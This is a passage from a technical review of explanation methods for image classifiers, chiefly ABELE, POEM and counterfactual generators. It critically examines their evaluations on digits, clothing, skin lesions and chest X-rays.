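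ProtoPNet's accuracy with DenseNet-161 depends heavily on the set-up. Chen and colleagues originally reported 80.1%, while Lin and Wright got 76.1% and Jia and colleagues got 83.3%. The 7.2-point gap between the last two is about as wide as the range of the whole table.

Comparisons with ordinary networks are just as sensitive to whose results are used. According to Carretero and colleagues, OPAL is more accurate on birds than an ordinary ConvNeXt-Tiny, which scored 84.2% in their tests. Janusz and colleagues report 88.4% for the same network, higher than both OPAL and ProtoQuant. OPAL's advantage may therefore reflect a weak baseline.

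The interpretability measures can't be compared with one another either, and most of them are automatic. Only the AMP and LucidPPN papers include user studies. AMP's participants gave ratings, while LucidPPN's answered questions that had right and wrong answers. The papers on the other four networks rely on automatic scores and selected examples. The LucidPPN study also tested PIP-Net, which has short explanations and a purity of 0.93, but people who saw its evidence for two species guessed its choice only ten percentage points more often than chance.

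## ABELE: explaining decisions on digits and clothing with generated images

Unlike part-prototype networks, ABELE can explain a classifier that is already in use. A decoder generates ABELE's exemplars and counterexemplars, so the explanation depends partly on which images the decoder can produce.

### Codes that decode to plausible images

In an ordinary autoencoder, most possible codes (short vectors) don't belong to any training image, and the decoder may turn them into smudges. ABELE has to try many new codes, so it uses an adversarial autoencoder. *Adversarial Autoencoders* (Makhzani, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2015) introduced this design so that such codes would also decode to realistic images.

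Training has two phases for every batch of images. In the reconstruction phase, the encoder and decoder adjust their weights so that the rebuilt images come closer to the originals. The regularisation phase controls where the codes lie. The designer first chooses a distribution $p(z)$ for the codes, usually a bell curve in each dimension. This is called the prior, although it concerns codes and not images. The encoder produces a distribution of its own,

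$$q(z) = \int q(z \mid x)\, p_d(x)\, dx,$$

where $p_d(x)$ is the distribution of the training images and $q(z \mid x)$ is the distribution of codes for image $x$. A third network, the discriminator, receives some codes from the prior and some from the encoder and learns to tell them apart. The encoder then adjusts its weights to fool the discriminator. If it succeeds, $q(z)$ matches $p(z)$, and a code drawn at random from the bell curve resembles the code of a real image.

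Makhzani and colleagues trained one of these autoencoders on MNIST digits with only two numbers per code. The codes filled the bell curve without visible holes, with sharp borders between the digits. A variational autoencoder, which shapes its codes with a formula instead of a discriminator, left several regions empty.

ABELE also uses the discriminator as a filter, rejecting any code that scores below 0.5. This is a weaker check than it sounds, because the discriminator judges the code and never sees the decoded picture. The best possible discriminator would give code $z$ the score

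$$D(z) = \frac{p(z)}{p(z) + q(z)},$$

which is 0.5 everywhere if the encoder has matched the prior. The better the training has worked, the less the filter can detect. Russo, Metta and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI in Time-Sensitive Scenarios*, measured the scores of real MNIST digits with their own discriminator and found a mean of 0.349 and a median of 0.310. They set their threshold at 0.35, which more than half of those real digits would fail.

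### Finding neighbours and rules with LORE

ABELE takes the rest of its procedure from LORE, a method for explaining decisions about rows of a table. *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2018) illustrates LORE with a 22-year-old clerk with an income of 800 whose loan application a model has refused. LORE generates similar applicants, runs the model on each of them, and fits a decision tree to the outputs. In the example, the clerk's branch of the tree leads to a refusal for any clerk aged 25 or under with an income of at most 900.

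Four other branches lead to approval. The clerk could reach one with an income above 900 and another with a different job, while the other two would each take two changes. LORE keeps the branches with the fewest unmet conditions, which here are the first two. It doesn't account for how hard a change is, so a small pay rise counts the same as a new occupation.

If LORE invented applicants at random, nearly all of them might be refused, and the tree would have little to learn from. LORE instead breeds them with a genetic algorithm. It starts with copies of the original applicant, swaps features between copies, changes some features at random and keeps the fittest, for ten generations. One run produces 500 neighbours with the same decision as the original, using the fitness score

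$$\text{fitness}_{=}(z) = I_{b(z)=b(x)} + \big(1 - d(x,z)\big) - I_{z=x}.$$

Here $b$ is the black box and $d$ is a distance between 0 and 1. Each $I$ equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. A neighbour at distance 0.1 scores 1.9 if it gets the same decision and 0.9 if it does not, while an exact copy of the applicant scores 1. A second run produces 500 neighbours with a different decision by replacing the first condition with $b(z) \neq b(x)$. The fittest neighbours in this run lie just across the decision boundary, where examples are most useful for training the tree.

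### ABELE step by step

Random changes to the pixels of an image would mostly add specks. ABELE therefore runs LORE's search on codes:

1. The encoder turns the image $x$ into a code $z$.
2. The genetic search breeds codes close to $z$, half for the same label and half for other labels.
3. The discriminator rejects some codes, and the decoder turns the rest into images.
4. The black box labels these images, and ABELE attaches each label to the corresponding code.
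5. A decision tree, the surrogate, learns to predict the labels from the codes.
6. ABELE reads off the rule, which is the list of conditions on the branch that $z$ follows. It also reads off the counter-rules, which are the branches leading to other labels with the fewest conditions that $z$ fails.
7. ABELE generates random codes and keeps those that satisfy the rule or a counter-rule. After another check by the discriminator, the decoder turns them into exemplars or counterexemplars.

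The search has to decode each code into an image and label it with the black box as it goes, because the code's fitness depends on that label. With LORE's settings, one explanation requires about 11,000 labelled images. Russo and colleagues found that ABELE took 230 to 335 seconds per image on average, depending on the dataset and the classifier.

ABELE shows decoded images instead of its rules because the rules would be no use to a reader. Russo and colleagues give the example of an image with the code (0.8, −0.34, 0.58, −0.13) and a counter-rule that requires the first number to be below 1.3, the second above −0.45 and the third at least 0.60. Only the third condition fails, and raising the third number to 0.64 satisfies it. A reader couldn't tell from these numbers whether the change would tilt a digit or open its loop.

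Guidotti and colleagues do not describe a final query to the black box in step 7. Because the tree only approximates the black box, a code that satisfies the rule for "9" may decode to an image that the black box classifies as a 4. ABELE would present that image as an exemplar even though it is not one. Russo and colleagues added the missing check in POEM, their successor to ABELE.

### A nine that turns into a four or a seven

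One worked example in the ABELE paper is a handwritten 9 that a neural network classified correctly. ABELE generated three exemplars and two counterexemplars for it. One exemplar looks very much like a 4, but the top of its loop is closed and the network classifies it as a 9. One counterexemplar has a gap at the top of the loop, and the network classifies it as a 4. In the other, the lower part of the loop is too thin, and the network classifies it as a 7.

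The exemplar that resembles a 4 is probably the most informative of the five, because it suggests that a closed loop affects the classification more than the digit's overall shape does. But that exemplar and the counterexemplar labelled 4 may differ in more than the gap in the loop. Every image in this example is generated from a code of only four numbers, so a change that opens the loop may also alter the slant or thickness of the strokes. To isolate the effect of the gap, someone could close it by hand in the counterexemplar and query the network again, but Guidotti and colleagues report no such test.

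They did generate images in between. If $h_c$ is the code of a counterexemplar, the codes

$$h^{(i)} = z + \frac{i}{m}\,(h_c - z), \qquad i = 1, \ldots, m-1,$$

lie at equal steps along the line from the original to the counterexemplar. Decoding them gives a sequence in which the 9 gradually changes into a 4 or a 7. Where the label switches, two neighbouring images differ much less than the two ends of the sequence do, so there are fewer possible reasons for the switch.

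ABELE works in the same way on Fashion-MNIST. A boot whose neck is not clearly defined becomes a sneaker for the network, for example.

### A map of permitted variation

ABELE also produces a heatmap. For each pixel $i$, it subtracts the value in every exemplar $\tilde h_e$ from the value in the original image and takes the median of the differences:

$$s[i] = \operatorname{median}_{e}\big(x[i] - \tilde h_e[i]\big) = x[i] - \operatorname{median}_{e}\, \tilde h_e[i]$$

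The second form follows because $x[i]$ is the same in every difference. The heatmap is therefore the original image minus a "median exemplar". Yellow marks places where the two agree, blue marks strokes found only in the original, and red marks strokes found only in the exemplars. From the map for the 9, Guidotti and colleagues conclude that the loop could be more compact without changing the label, but that the leg, which is yellow, has to stay as it is.

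The conclusion about the leg does not follow. Suppose a pixel in the leg has the value 230 in the original and the values 230, 220 and 0 in the three exemplars. The median difference is 10, so the pixel looks yellow. Yet the network still classifies the exemplar with the value 0 as a 9, so an image can keep that label without the pixel. If all three exemplars had matched the original, that would only show that the search had not varied the pixel. The empty corners of the image are also yellow, because nobody writes there.

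The map thus shows how the exemplars vary and does not measure a pixel's effect on the score. Measuring that effect would require changing the pixel and comparing scores, but the formula contains no scores. Guidotti and colleagues also say that the map highlights areas pushing the image towards another class, but the formula leaves out the counterexemplars. Even the changes the map permits may alter the predicted class when combined, because each pixel's median can come from a different exemplar and the black box never labels the combined image.

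The decoder also leaves its own mark on the map. If $\tilde x$ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of the original, then

$$s[i] = \big(x[i] - \tilde x[i]\big) + \big(\tilde x[i] - \operatorname{median}_{e}\,\tilde h_e[i]\big).$$

The first term in brackets is the reconstruction error, which does not depend on the classifier. If the decoder blurs thin strokes, their edges will appear red or blue even when the exemplars are identical to the reconstruction.

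### Experiments without people

Guidotti and colleagues tested ABELE on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs of subjects such as aeroplanes, cars and cats. For each dataset, they explained a random forest and a neural network. They trained the autoencoders on 80% of the test images and evaluated the explanations on the other 20%. The last two columns give the autoencoder's reconstruction error, measured as the root mean square difference between original and rebuilt pixels.

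| Dataset | Numbers per image | Numbers per code | Random forest accuracy | Neural network accuracy | Error in training | Error on test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 4 | 96.9% | 99.2% | 39.80 | 43.64 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 784 | 8 | 86.5% | 92.1% | 27.41 | 30.15 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 16 | 46.1% | 92.2% | 20.26 | 45.12 |

Guidotti and colleagues first compared ABELE's fidelity with LIME's. LIME is a widely used method that hides parts of an image and fits a linear model to the black box's responses. On all three datasets, ABELE's trees agreed with the random forests more often than LIME's models did. For the neural networks, LIME's fidelity was slightly higher but varied more from image to image. They conclude that ABELE's surrogate is more faithful, which is true for the random forests but not for the neural networks.

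The measurement is also questionable. The formula compares the tree with the black box on the neighbourhood $H$, the same codes the tree learned from, and a large enough tree could memorise them. Each method also has its own neighbourhood, and some are easier than others. If 95% of the images in a neighbourhood share a label, a surrogate that always gives that label scores 95%. In a balanced neighbourhood like ABELE's, it would score only about 50%, so the comparison may well understate ABELE's advantage.

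Guidotti and colleagues say they could not carry out a study with people, so their second experiment used a nearest-neighbour classifier instead, which gives each new image the label of the most similar training example. They trained it only on exemplars and counterexemplars. With one to four training examples, ABELE's images led to better accuracy than prototypes selected by MMD-critic or by k-medoids, a clustering method. With more examples, MMD-critic did better. Accuracy was measured on real images, so it shows how typical the examples are of their classes, but it doesn't test whether they explain the black box or help anyone.

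In the masking experiment, Guidotti and colleagues covered the pixels with the lowest values in the heatmap and counted how often the label stayed the same. ABELE did best on CIFAR-10 with black, grey and white masks. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST it was among the best with grey or white masks, but with black masks it was about average on Fashion-MNIST and poor on MNIST.

Taken literally, this procedure covers the red areas first, then the yellow, then the blue. That contradicts Guidotti and colleagues' reading of the map, in which yellow areas are essential and blue ones can change. Ignoring the sign of the values would not help, because the yellow areas would then be covered first. The weak result with black masks is consistent with this problem. Painting MNIST's black background black has no effect, so the result depends entirely on which strokes are covered, and these include many of the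 yellow ones.

The last experiments measured how much the heatmap $s$ changes when the image changes a little:

$$\max_{x_i} \frac{\|s_i - s\|_2}{\|x_i - x\|_2}$$

The comparison images $x_i$ are similar real images with the same label when measuring coherence, and noisy versions of the original when measuring stability. Lower values are better for both. The table gives the averages for the neural networks and includes plain gradient maps, which show how strongly the class score responds to each pixel.

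| Dataset | Coherence: ABELE | LIME | Gradient map | Stability: ABELE | LIME | Gradient map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.380 | 1.475 | 0.391 | 0.380 | 1.485 | 0.393 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.451 | 1.618 | 0.413 | 0.455 | 1.616 | 0.415 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.575 | 1.919 | 0.471 | 0.575 | 1.898 | 0.468 |

ABELE performs far better than LIME, but the gradient maps outperform it on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. The gradient maps don't work for random forests, which have no gradients, so LIME is the only comparison there, and ABELE outperforms it by a wide margin.

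The size of ABELE's lead over LIME is hard to interpret. ABELE's map is the image minus the median exemplar, so if noise left the exemplars unchanged, the map would change exactly as much as the image and the ratio would be 1. To get 0.380, the exemplars would have to reproduce most of the random specks, which a decoder working from four numbers can't do. Guidotti and colleagues therefore probably rescaled the maps before comparing them. Halving a map's contrast halves its ratio without altering the pattern, so part of the gap between methods may come from differences in scale.

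### Faster explanations with POEM

POEM reduces the waiting time by preparing explanations in advance. It runs ABELE on up to 5,000 images and stores the code, neighbourhood and tree for each. When a new image arrives, POEM looks for the nearest stored code that meets three conditions. The black box must give both images the same label, the new code must lie inside the stored neighbourhood, and both codes must follow the same branch of the stored tree. If no stored code qualifies, POEM runs ABELE on the new image.

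On MNIST, POEM found a suitable stored tree for 98.0% of images with the random forest and 95.8% with the neural network. For the neural network, the average explanation time fell from 230 seconds to 15. On a 26-class set of handwritten letters, only about 72% of images had a match, and explanations took between 35 and 51 seconds. These times exclude preparation. At ABELE's average speeds, 5,000 MNIST explanations would take between 13 and 17 days if computed one after another.

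POEM also changes how the pictures are chosen. It generates ten times as many exemplars as the user wants and displays the ones furthest from the original, to show the variety within the class. It looks for counterexemplars close to the original, moving the code in small steps until the label changes. With the same image, classifier and tree, more distant exemplars give a different median exemplar and so a different heatmap, which confirms that the heatmap partly reflects the method designers' choices.

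Some of POEM's counterexemplars look mislabelled. The classifier labels one a T-shirt, but to a person it looks more like trousers. The classifier's boundary between the two classes may be in an odd place, which a user would want to know. Or the decoder may have generated an image unlike any real garment, in which case the label is little evidence of how the classifier treats real photographs.

Russo and colleagues say that POEM's heatmaps are more insightful than ABELE's. They tested POEM's maps by removing the highest-ranked pixels first, and the classifier's confidence fell steeply. But they give no such result for ABELE, and they leave a user study for future work.

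### What the decoder cannot draw

ABELE's tree learns only how the black box labels images generated by the decoder. Suppose a dot in the corner made the network label any 9 as a 7. A decoder trained on ordinary digits would never generate the dot, so ABELE might show a 9 with a thin loop instead. The network would label that image a 7, but the user would not find out about the dot. The compression traces that Hoffmann and colleagues added to ProtoPNet's training photographs would probably stay hidden in the same way, because decoders with short codes lose fine detail.

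On CIFAR-10 the decoder is a serious limitation. Its error on test images is 45.12, more than twice its training error, so the autoencoder seems to have fitted its 8,000 training images without learning to reconstruct new ones. The images generated around a new photograph's code may therefore be poor likenesses, and the tree then describes the network's decisions about those images. The tree can still score well on fidelity, because fidelity compares it with the network only on decoded images. Guidotti and colleagues printed no CIFAR-10 explanations, for lack of space, so readers can't judge the pictures. Larger photographs bring further difficulties. Metta, Guidotti and colleagues (2023) report in *Exemplars and Counterexemplars Explanations for Image Classifiers, Targeting Skin Lesion Labeling* that an ordinary adversarial autoencoder trained on skin lesions kept producing the same few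 images.

A better decoder would not solve the underlying problem. *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* (Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues, 2023) used three methods to alter an image of a 9 so that the same simple neural network would classify it as a 7. The first changed the pixels as little as possible and produced an image almost indistinguishable from the original. The second produced what looked like an adversarial example, an image altered to fool a classifier. The third searched the codes of a variational autoencoder, much as ABELE searches those of its own autoencoder, and produced a believable 7. The network gave all three images a very high probability of being a 7, so these probabilities can't be used to tell which image best explains its behaviour.

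Altmeyer and colleagues suspect that the 7 looks believable largely because of the autoencoder. Their own method has no separate image generator. It uses the classifier's logits to estimate what the classifier has learned about sevens, and it looks for images consistent with that estimate. If the classifier has learned little about how sevens look, the result will not look like a 7, which they regard as useful information about the classifier. The method needs gradients, so it can't replace ABELE for a random forest.

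More recent work makes the same criticism of generators. *Looking in the mirror* (2025) argues that counterfactual images can fail to match a model's exact decision logic. Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, object that generators explain one black box with another. If the image looks odd, it is hard to tell whether the classifier or the generator caused it. Their method instead finds a small set of pixels in a similar real image that is enough for the classifier to recognise the target class, then moves pixels in the original towards those values until the label changes. The result need not look realistic, because its purpose is to show what the classifier will accept.

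Sevellec, Fromont and colleagues (2026), in *CounterFlow*, keep a generator but drop the decoder, because poor reconstruction can limit the quality of the images. To learn how to turn nines into sevens, CounterFlow pairs images that the classifier calls 9 with similar ones that it calls 7. A network learns the direction from $x_0$ to $x_1$ at every point on the straight line between them. A second training term rewards steps that raise the classifier's score for "7". To explain a new image, CounterFlow starts from its pixels and follows the learned directions:

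$$\frac{dx_t}{dt} = v(x_t, t, y_0, y_1), \qquad 0 \le t \le 1,$$

where $y_0$ and $y_1$ are the old and new labels. The second training term needs the classifier's gradients, so CounterFlow doesn't work with a black box that returns only labels.

CounterFlow works on pixels, which removes the reconstruction error, and it could in principle draw a dot in the corner. But it learns from pairs of ordinary digits that a variational autoencoder has matched for similarity, so it still tends to produce ordinary sevens. Sevellec and colleagues evaluate its realism, its speed and how often it produces the intended label. An ordinary-looking 7 would do well on all three even if the classifier were relying on the dot. According to *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025), most evaluations of such images have also focused on image quality and on keeping the change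 small.

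## Counterexemplars in medical imaging

Anyone can judge a counterexemplar of a handwritten digit, but only specialists can tell whether a generated medical image is plausible. A wrong idea of how a medical classifier works could also affect a patient's treatment. Researchers have used ABELE to explain a skin lesion classifier, and a related method, Progressive Exaggeration, to explain chest X-ray classifiers.

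### The skin-lesion classifier

For its 2019 competition, the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) published 25,331 labelled close-up photographs of skin lesions in eight categories. The categories include melanoma, the most dangerous skin cancer, and melanocytic nevus, the ordinary mole. The organisers withheld the labels of another 8,238 photographs for the official test, which has a ninth category for lesions of any other kind.

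Metta and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet, on 80% of the labelled photographs. Its balanced accuracy, which is the share of images classified correctly in each category, averaged over the categories, was 0.838 on the other 20% but only 0.488 on the official test.

They suggest that the ninth category may have lowered the official score, because they had not tuned the network to reject unfamiliar lesions. That explains only a small part of the drop. If the network had got every image in the ninth category wrong and done as well as before on the other eight, it would have scored 8 × 0.838 / 9, or about 0.74. To score 0.488, it must have averaged at most 0.55 on the eight categories it had learned. Photographs of the same lesion may have fallen on both sides of the 80/20 split, which would have inflated the first score, or the official photographs may differ from those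 in the split.

Two other papers by the same group, *Explainable Deep Image Classifiers for Skin Lesion Diagnosis* (Metta, Beretta and colleagues, 2021) and *Advancing Dermatological Diagnostics* (Metta, Beretta and colleagues, 2024), report 0.838 as a test-set score and omit 0.488. The recall figures for each category in the 2024 paper average 0.889, which matches neither score.

ABELE can explain wrong decisions as well as right ones, so the classifier's poor accuracy doesn't invalidate the explanations. But with such poor accuracy, persuading doctors to trust the classifier more would not necessarily help their patients.

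### Growing the autoencoder in stages

ABELE needs an autoencoder that can generate many different lesions. The ordinary one that Metta and colleagues tried first kept repeating a few images, a failure known as mode collapse. If one kind of output fools the discriminator, the network trained to fool it can keep producing that kind until the discriminator learns to detect it, then switch to another. Mode collapse would ruin ABELE's explanations because, if all the codes near a mole's code decode to much the same picture, the classifier gives them the same label and the surrogate tree has no differences in label to learn from.

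Metta and colleagues say the causes of mode collapse are still unclear, but they list several likely ones. Medical datasets are small and unbalanced, and large images take up so much memory that the network can process only a few at a time. The network also has to learn the overall shape of a lesion and its fine texture at once.

Training starts with small images. The first autoencoder has one block of convolutional layers in the encoder and one in the decoder, and it learns to reconstruct lesion images shrunk to 7 × 7 pixels. Its weights then initialise a larger autoencoder with two blocks on each side, which works on 14 × 14 pixels. The image size doubles at each stage until the sixth autoencoder handles 224 × 224 pixels. Earlier layers keep learning as new ones are added, so the network can learn the rough shape first and add texture later.

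The code has 256 numbers, or latent features, at every stage. The final-stage image has 588 times as many numbers, but the 7 × 7 colour image in the first stage has only 147, so the first autoencoder could copy its input. To guard against this, Metta and colleagues add noise to the images and train the network to rebuild the clean versions. They also widen the discriminator at each stage and let it compare the items in a batch, so that it can reject a batch whose items are too similar.

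They report that these measures together greatly reduced the collapse, but they don't test each one separately, so it is unclear how much the staged growth contributed. The reconstruction error was 0.08 for the most common kind of lesion and 0.24 for the rarest. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an error of 0.24 is about 61 on the 0–255 scale, which is worse than the error of 45 that made ABELE's CIFAR-10 explanations doubtful. The decoder is therefore least reliable for rare lesions, which doctors also see least often.

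### One mole and its neighbours

In the group's published example, the classifier labelled a photograph a melanocytic nevus. ABELE generated codes around it, and the classifier labelled the decoded images as 41 nevi, 18 basal cell carcinomas (a common skin cancer), 4 actinic keratoses (rough patches caused by sunlight), 26 benign keratoses and 11 dermatofibromas (harmless lumps). The surrogate tree then produced a rule with six conditions:

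$$h_7 > -1.01,\quad h_{99} \le 0.07,\quad h_{225} > -0.75,\quad h_{255} \le -0.02,\quad h_{238} > 0.15,\quad h_{137} \le -0.14 \;\Rightarrow\; \text{nevus}$$

Here $h_i$ is latent feature $i$. The counter-rule has a single condition. If feature 7 falls to −1.01 or below, the tree's label changes to basal cell carcinoma.

None of the neighbours is a melanoma, the diagnosis a doctor most wants to rule out when looking at a mole. This shows only that the search did not produce a melanoma image. The classifier may still have been close to calling this mole a melanoma.

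A counterexemplar need not show the most likely or most dangerous mistake, which can surprise a doctor. In a second example, a basal cell carcinoma had 34 nevi, 28 dermatofibromas and 14 vascular lesions among its neighbours. ABELE selected a vascular lesion as the counterexemplar, although it was the rarest of the three, because one threshold on feature 219 was enough to change the tree's label.

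As with digits, a reader would learn nothing from the rule, because feature 7 has no name and changing it may alter the lesion's colour, border and size at once. Metta and colleagues therefore use the rules only internally and show the doctor the photograph with its label, a map of areas that count for or against that label, four exemplars and a counterexemplar.

The counterexemplar is easier to read than the rule but less specific, because it can differ from the photograph in the other 255 features too. A dermatologist who notices a darker rim may wrongly think that the rim changed the label. The rule may also be partly due to chance, because a tree with 256 features to choose from can easily find a threshold that happens to separate a few hundred codes. None of the three papers reports how well the trees predict the labels of new codes.

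In their 2024 paper, Metta and colleagues tested the map by removing pixels from 200 images, starting with those the map ranked highest, and measuring how quickly the classifier's score fell. The area under the resulting curve, where lower is better, was 0.461 for ABELE, 0.711 for LORE and 0.736 for LIME. But ABELE ranks single pixels, while the other two rank whole segments. Removing scattered pixels damages the texture of the entire lesion, which might confuse the classifier regardless of which pixels are removed. A comparison with randomly chosen pixels would show how much of the gap is due to this effect.

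### What the survey measured

The same paper reports an online survey with 156 participants, about 27% of whom had studied medicine or dermatology. It had ten questions, each with the same four parts:

1. Participants saw an unlabelled lesion with two exemplars and two counterexemplars, and chose between two possible diagnoses.
2. They saw another lesion with the classifier's label and rated their confidence in the label from 0 to 100.
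3. They saw the same lesion and label with ABELE's explanation, and rated their confidence again.
4. They rated how much the exemplars and counterexemplars had helped.

Nobody found out whether their answers were right. Nine of the classifier's ten labels were correct. The label in question 6 was wrong, but the pictures supported it.

In the first part, participants chose the right diagnosis 82.02% of the time (91.26% for those with medical training and 78.67% for the others). Metta and colleagues take this as evidence that the explanations help people, particularly experts, classify lesions. But no group did the task without explanations, so the survey can't show whether the explanations helped. People with medical training would presumably do better than laypeople either way. Someone with no medical knowledge could also do well by choosing whichever pair of pictures looked more like the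 lesion.

The explanations raised average confidence from 67.69 to 77.12. The papers report no standard deviations, so it is hard to say how large this rise is compared with the differences between people. Among participants over 55, however, confidence started low and fell further.

The largest rise in confidence, reported as 21.95%, came in question 6, where the classifier was wrong. Confidence before the explanation was 53.08, the lowest for any question, so participants had reason to doubt the label, but the pictures led many of them to trust it. This result comes from a single image, and low initial confidence leaves more room for a rise. Still, the result agrees with the *HIVE* study of ProtoPNet, in which explanations also made people trust wrong predictions.

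Metta and colleagues then compared confidence before, during and after the wrong advice:

| Participants | Questions 1–5 | Question 6 (wrong label) | Questions 7–10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 68.75 | 60.03 | 66.71 |
| Medical experts | 78.04 | 56.19 | 63.95 |

Experts' confidence was 14 points lower after question 6 than before it, but the drop across all participants was not statistically significant. This makes sense, because only someone who knows skin lesions could notice that the label in question 6 was wrong. The last four lesions may also have been harder to judge, and no comparison group saw a correct label in question 6. The experts' loss of trust may have been a sensible correction, since the classifier scored 0.488 on the official test, though the papers treat it as a harm caused by wrong advice.

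The 2024 paper also claims that experts gained confidence from detailed technical explanations and laypeople from simple visual ones. The survey design can't support this, since everyone saw the same kind of explanation.

A test of whether explanations improve diagnosis would have doctors diagnose lesions with the classifier's label alone and with the label plus an explanation, then compare the number of correct diagnoses. It would need to include a realistic share of wrong labels. When nine out of ten labels are correct, almost anything that makes people agree with the classifier looks beneficial.

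Studies on X-rays often measure attitudes too. *GANterfactual* compared generated counterexemplars with two kinds of heatmap for a pneumonia classifier. Participants who saw the counterexemplars were more satisfied, trusted the classifier more and formed better mental models of it. The last result is the most valuable because it concerns people's understanding of the classifier, although understanding it better doesn't necessarily make them better at recognising pneumonia.

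In *The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* (2023), two radiologists rated how confident they were that each of 240 predictions was correct, using either ordinary heatmaps or an animation that gradually changed the X-ray. Comparing such ratings for right and wrong predictions can show whether an explanation helps doctors tell the two apart.

*Gifsplanation via Latent Shift* (2021) reports one specialist reader's comments on these animations. The reader became more confident that the classifier used the right features for most conditions, though not for a collapsed lung. The reader also noticed that the classifier often seemed to use the edge of an abnormality, or everything except the abnormality, and that it missed some large masses even when it correctly predicted "mass". The classifier's developers could follow up these observations.

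### Exaggerating a disease on an X-ray

ABELE searches for a new set of codes for every image. *Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration* (Singla, Pollack and colleagues, 2019) instead trains a generator once and uses it on any image. The user chooses a probability $c$ for a condition such as cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, and the generator redraws the X-ray so that the classifier gives roughly that probability. Raising $c$ from 0 to 1 in steps produces a series of X-rays in which signs of the condition gradually appear.

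The method has an encoder $E$, a generator $G$ and a discriminator $D$, and the altered image is $x_c = G(E(x), c)$. Training solves

$$\min_{E,G}\,\max_D \;\; \lambda_1 L_{\text{real}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{class}} + \lambda_3 L_{\text{same}}.$$

The first term rewards images that the discriminator can't distinguish from real X-rays. The second penalises any gap between $c$ and the probability that the classifier gives to $x_c$. The third requires the generator to return the original image when $c$ equals the classifier's probability for that image, and to recover the original from an altered version.

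Reducing the second term requires the classifier's gradients, so the method, unlike ABELE, can't explain a random forest. Singla and colleagues nevertheless call the classifier a black box. After training, producing a new explanation requires neither gradients nor a search.

The third term did not keep the images very close to the originals. Only 27.9% of altered chest X-rays, at 128 × 128 pixels, were nearer in latent space to their own originals than to the altered versions of other X-rays, compared with 88.0% of face photographs with an added or removed smile. Singla and colleagues report that the generator kept the shape and size of the lungs but had trouble with the collarbones and breast tissue.

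Singla, Eslami and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining the Black-box Smoothly*, tried to fix this with a stricter version of the third term, at 256 × 256 pixels:

$$L(x, x') = \sum_j \frac{\|S_j(x) \odot (x - x')\|_1}{\sum S_j(x)} + D_{\text{KL}}\big(O(x)\,\|\,O(x')\big)$$

Here $x'$ is the reconstruction of $x$. $S_j(x)$ marks the pixels of one region, such as the heart. Dividing by the region's size stops large regions from outweighing small ones. $O(x)$ comes from a detector of foreign objects, such as pacemakers, and the second term penalises the generator if an object becomes harder to detect.

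To test whether the label changed, they took X-rays with a predicted probability below 0.2 or above 0.8 and generated versions at the opposite extreme. A change counted only if the probability moved by more than 0.8. They measured realism with the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of generated images with those of real ones and is lower for more realistic sets. The table compares the method with xGEM, which uses a variational autoencoder, and CycleGAN, which translates between healthy and diseased X-rays without using the classifier. It gives each distance as a multiple of CycleGAN's, first for X-rays that were initially negative and then for those that were initially positive.

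| Condition | Measure | Progressive Exaggeration, 2021 version | xGEM | CycleGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | Label changed | 91% | 91% | 43% |
| | Distance from real images | 4.3 / 2.4 | 12.5 / 5.6 | 1 / 1 |
| Fluid around the lungs | Label changed | 97% | 97% | 49% |
| | Distance from real images | 3.7 / 3.4 | 9.2 / 10.1 | 1 / 1 |
| Fluid in the lungs | Label changed | 98% | 66% | 57% |
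| | Distance from real images | 1.9 / 1.3 | 5.0 / 3.5 | 1 / 1 |

CycleGAN makes the most realistic images partly because it alters the originals very little, and about half of its images fail to change the label. The Fréchet distance compares whole sets of images, so it can't show whether an altered X-ray still looks like it came from the same patient.

Singla and colleagues also measured the width of the heart relative to the chest, which doctors use to diagnose cardiomegaly. On average, the ratio rose when the generator pushed the classifier's prediction towards "enlarged heart" and fell when it pushed the prediction the other way. This does not establish their conclusion that the classifier uses clinically relevant information. The generator has to produce realistic X-rays that score highly, and real X-rays that score highly tend to show large hearts. If the classifier relied on some other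 sign that usually accompanies a large heart, the generator might well produce both.

Twelve radiology residents then each assessed six X-rays with no explanation, a heatmap, a CycleGAN video and a video of the gradual change. They rated their agreement that they understood the classifier's assessment on a five-point scale. The average was significantly higher with the gradual video (3.72) than with no explanation (3.14), but not significantly higher than with the heatmap (3.31). According to the text, 57% of responses named the gradual video as the most helpful, but the paper's table gives a mean of 0.24 for the same question.

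The residents gave their own diagnosis before they saw any explanation and did not revise it afterwards, so this study doesn't measure whether explanations affect diagnosis either. Their reports of understanding the classifier are also uncertain evidence. In 23 responses without an explanation, residents said they understood the decision because it was correct or because they assumed the classifier reasoned as they did.

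### Diffusion models and ready-made generators

Diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images, can also produce counterexemplars. A common approach adds some noise to the patient's image and removes it in small steps, using the classifier's gradient at each step to push the image towards the new label. More noise makes it easier to change the label but preserves less of the original. The noise destroys fine details first and the model generates replacements, so a thin wire or the faint edge of a lesion may look different in the result. Running the classifier on the finished image shows whether the label changed, but realism and likeness to the patient need separate tests.

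Training a generator for every medical dataset takes a lot of work, as the six-stage autoencoder shows. Zeid and Bender (2026), in *SCE-LITE-HQ*, criticise existing methods for relying on dataset-specific generators and propose using large pretrained ones without retraining them. This would save a lot of work, but a generator trained mostly on everyday photographs may not produce realistic X-rays.

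### Changes the classifier did not need

A counterexemplar can contain changes unrelated to the new label. Singla and colleagues found that pacemakers hardly affect the classifier's decisions, yet with an ordinary reconstruction loss, the detector found only 40% of them again in the altered X-rays. The stricter loss raised this to 52%. For other hardware, it raised the rate from 32% to 63%. The detector is only 80% accurate, so some of the missing objects may still be in the images, but a doctor could easily conclude that a vanished pacemaker had mattered to the diagnosis.

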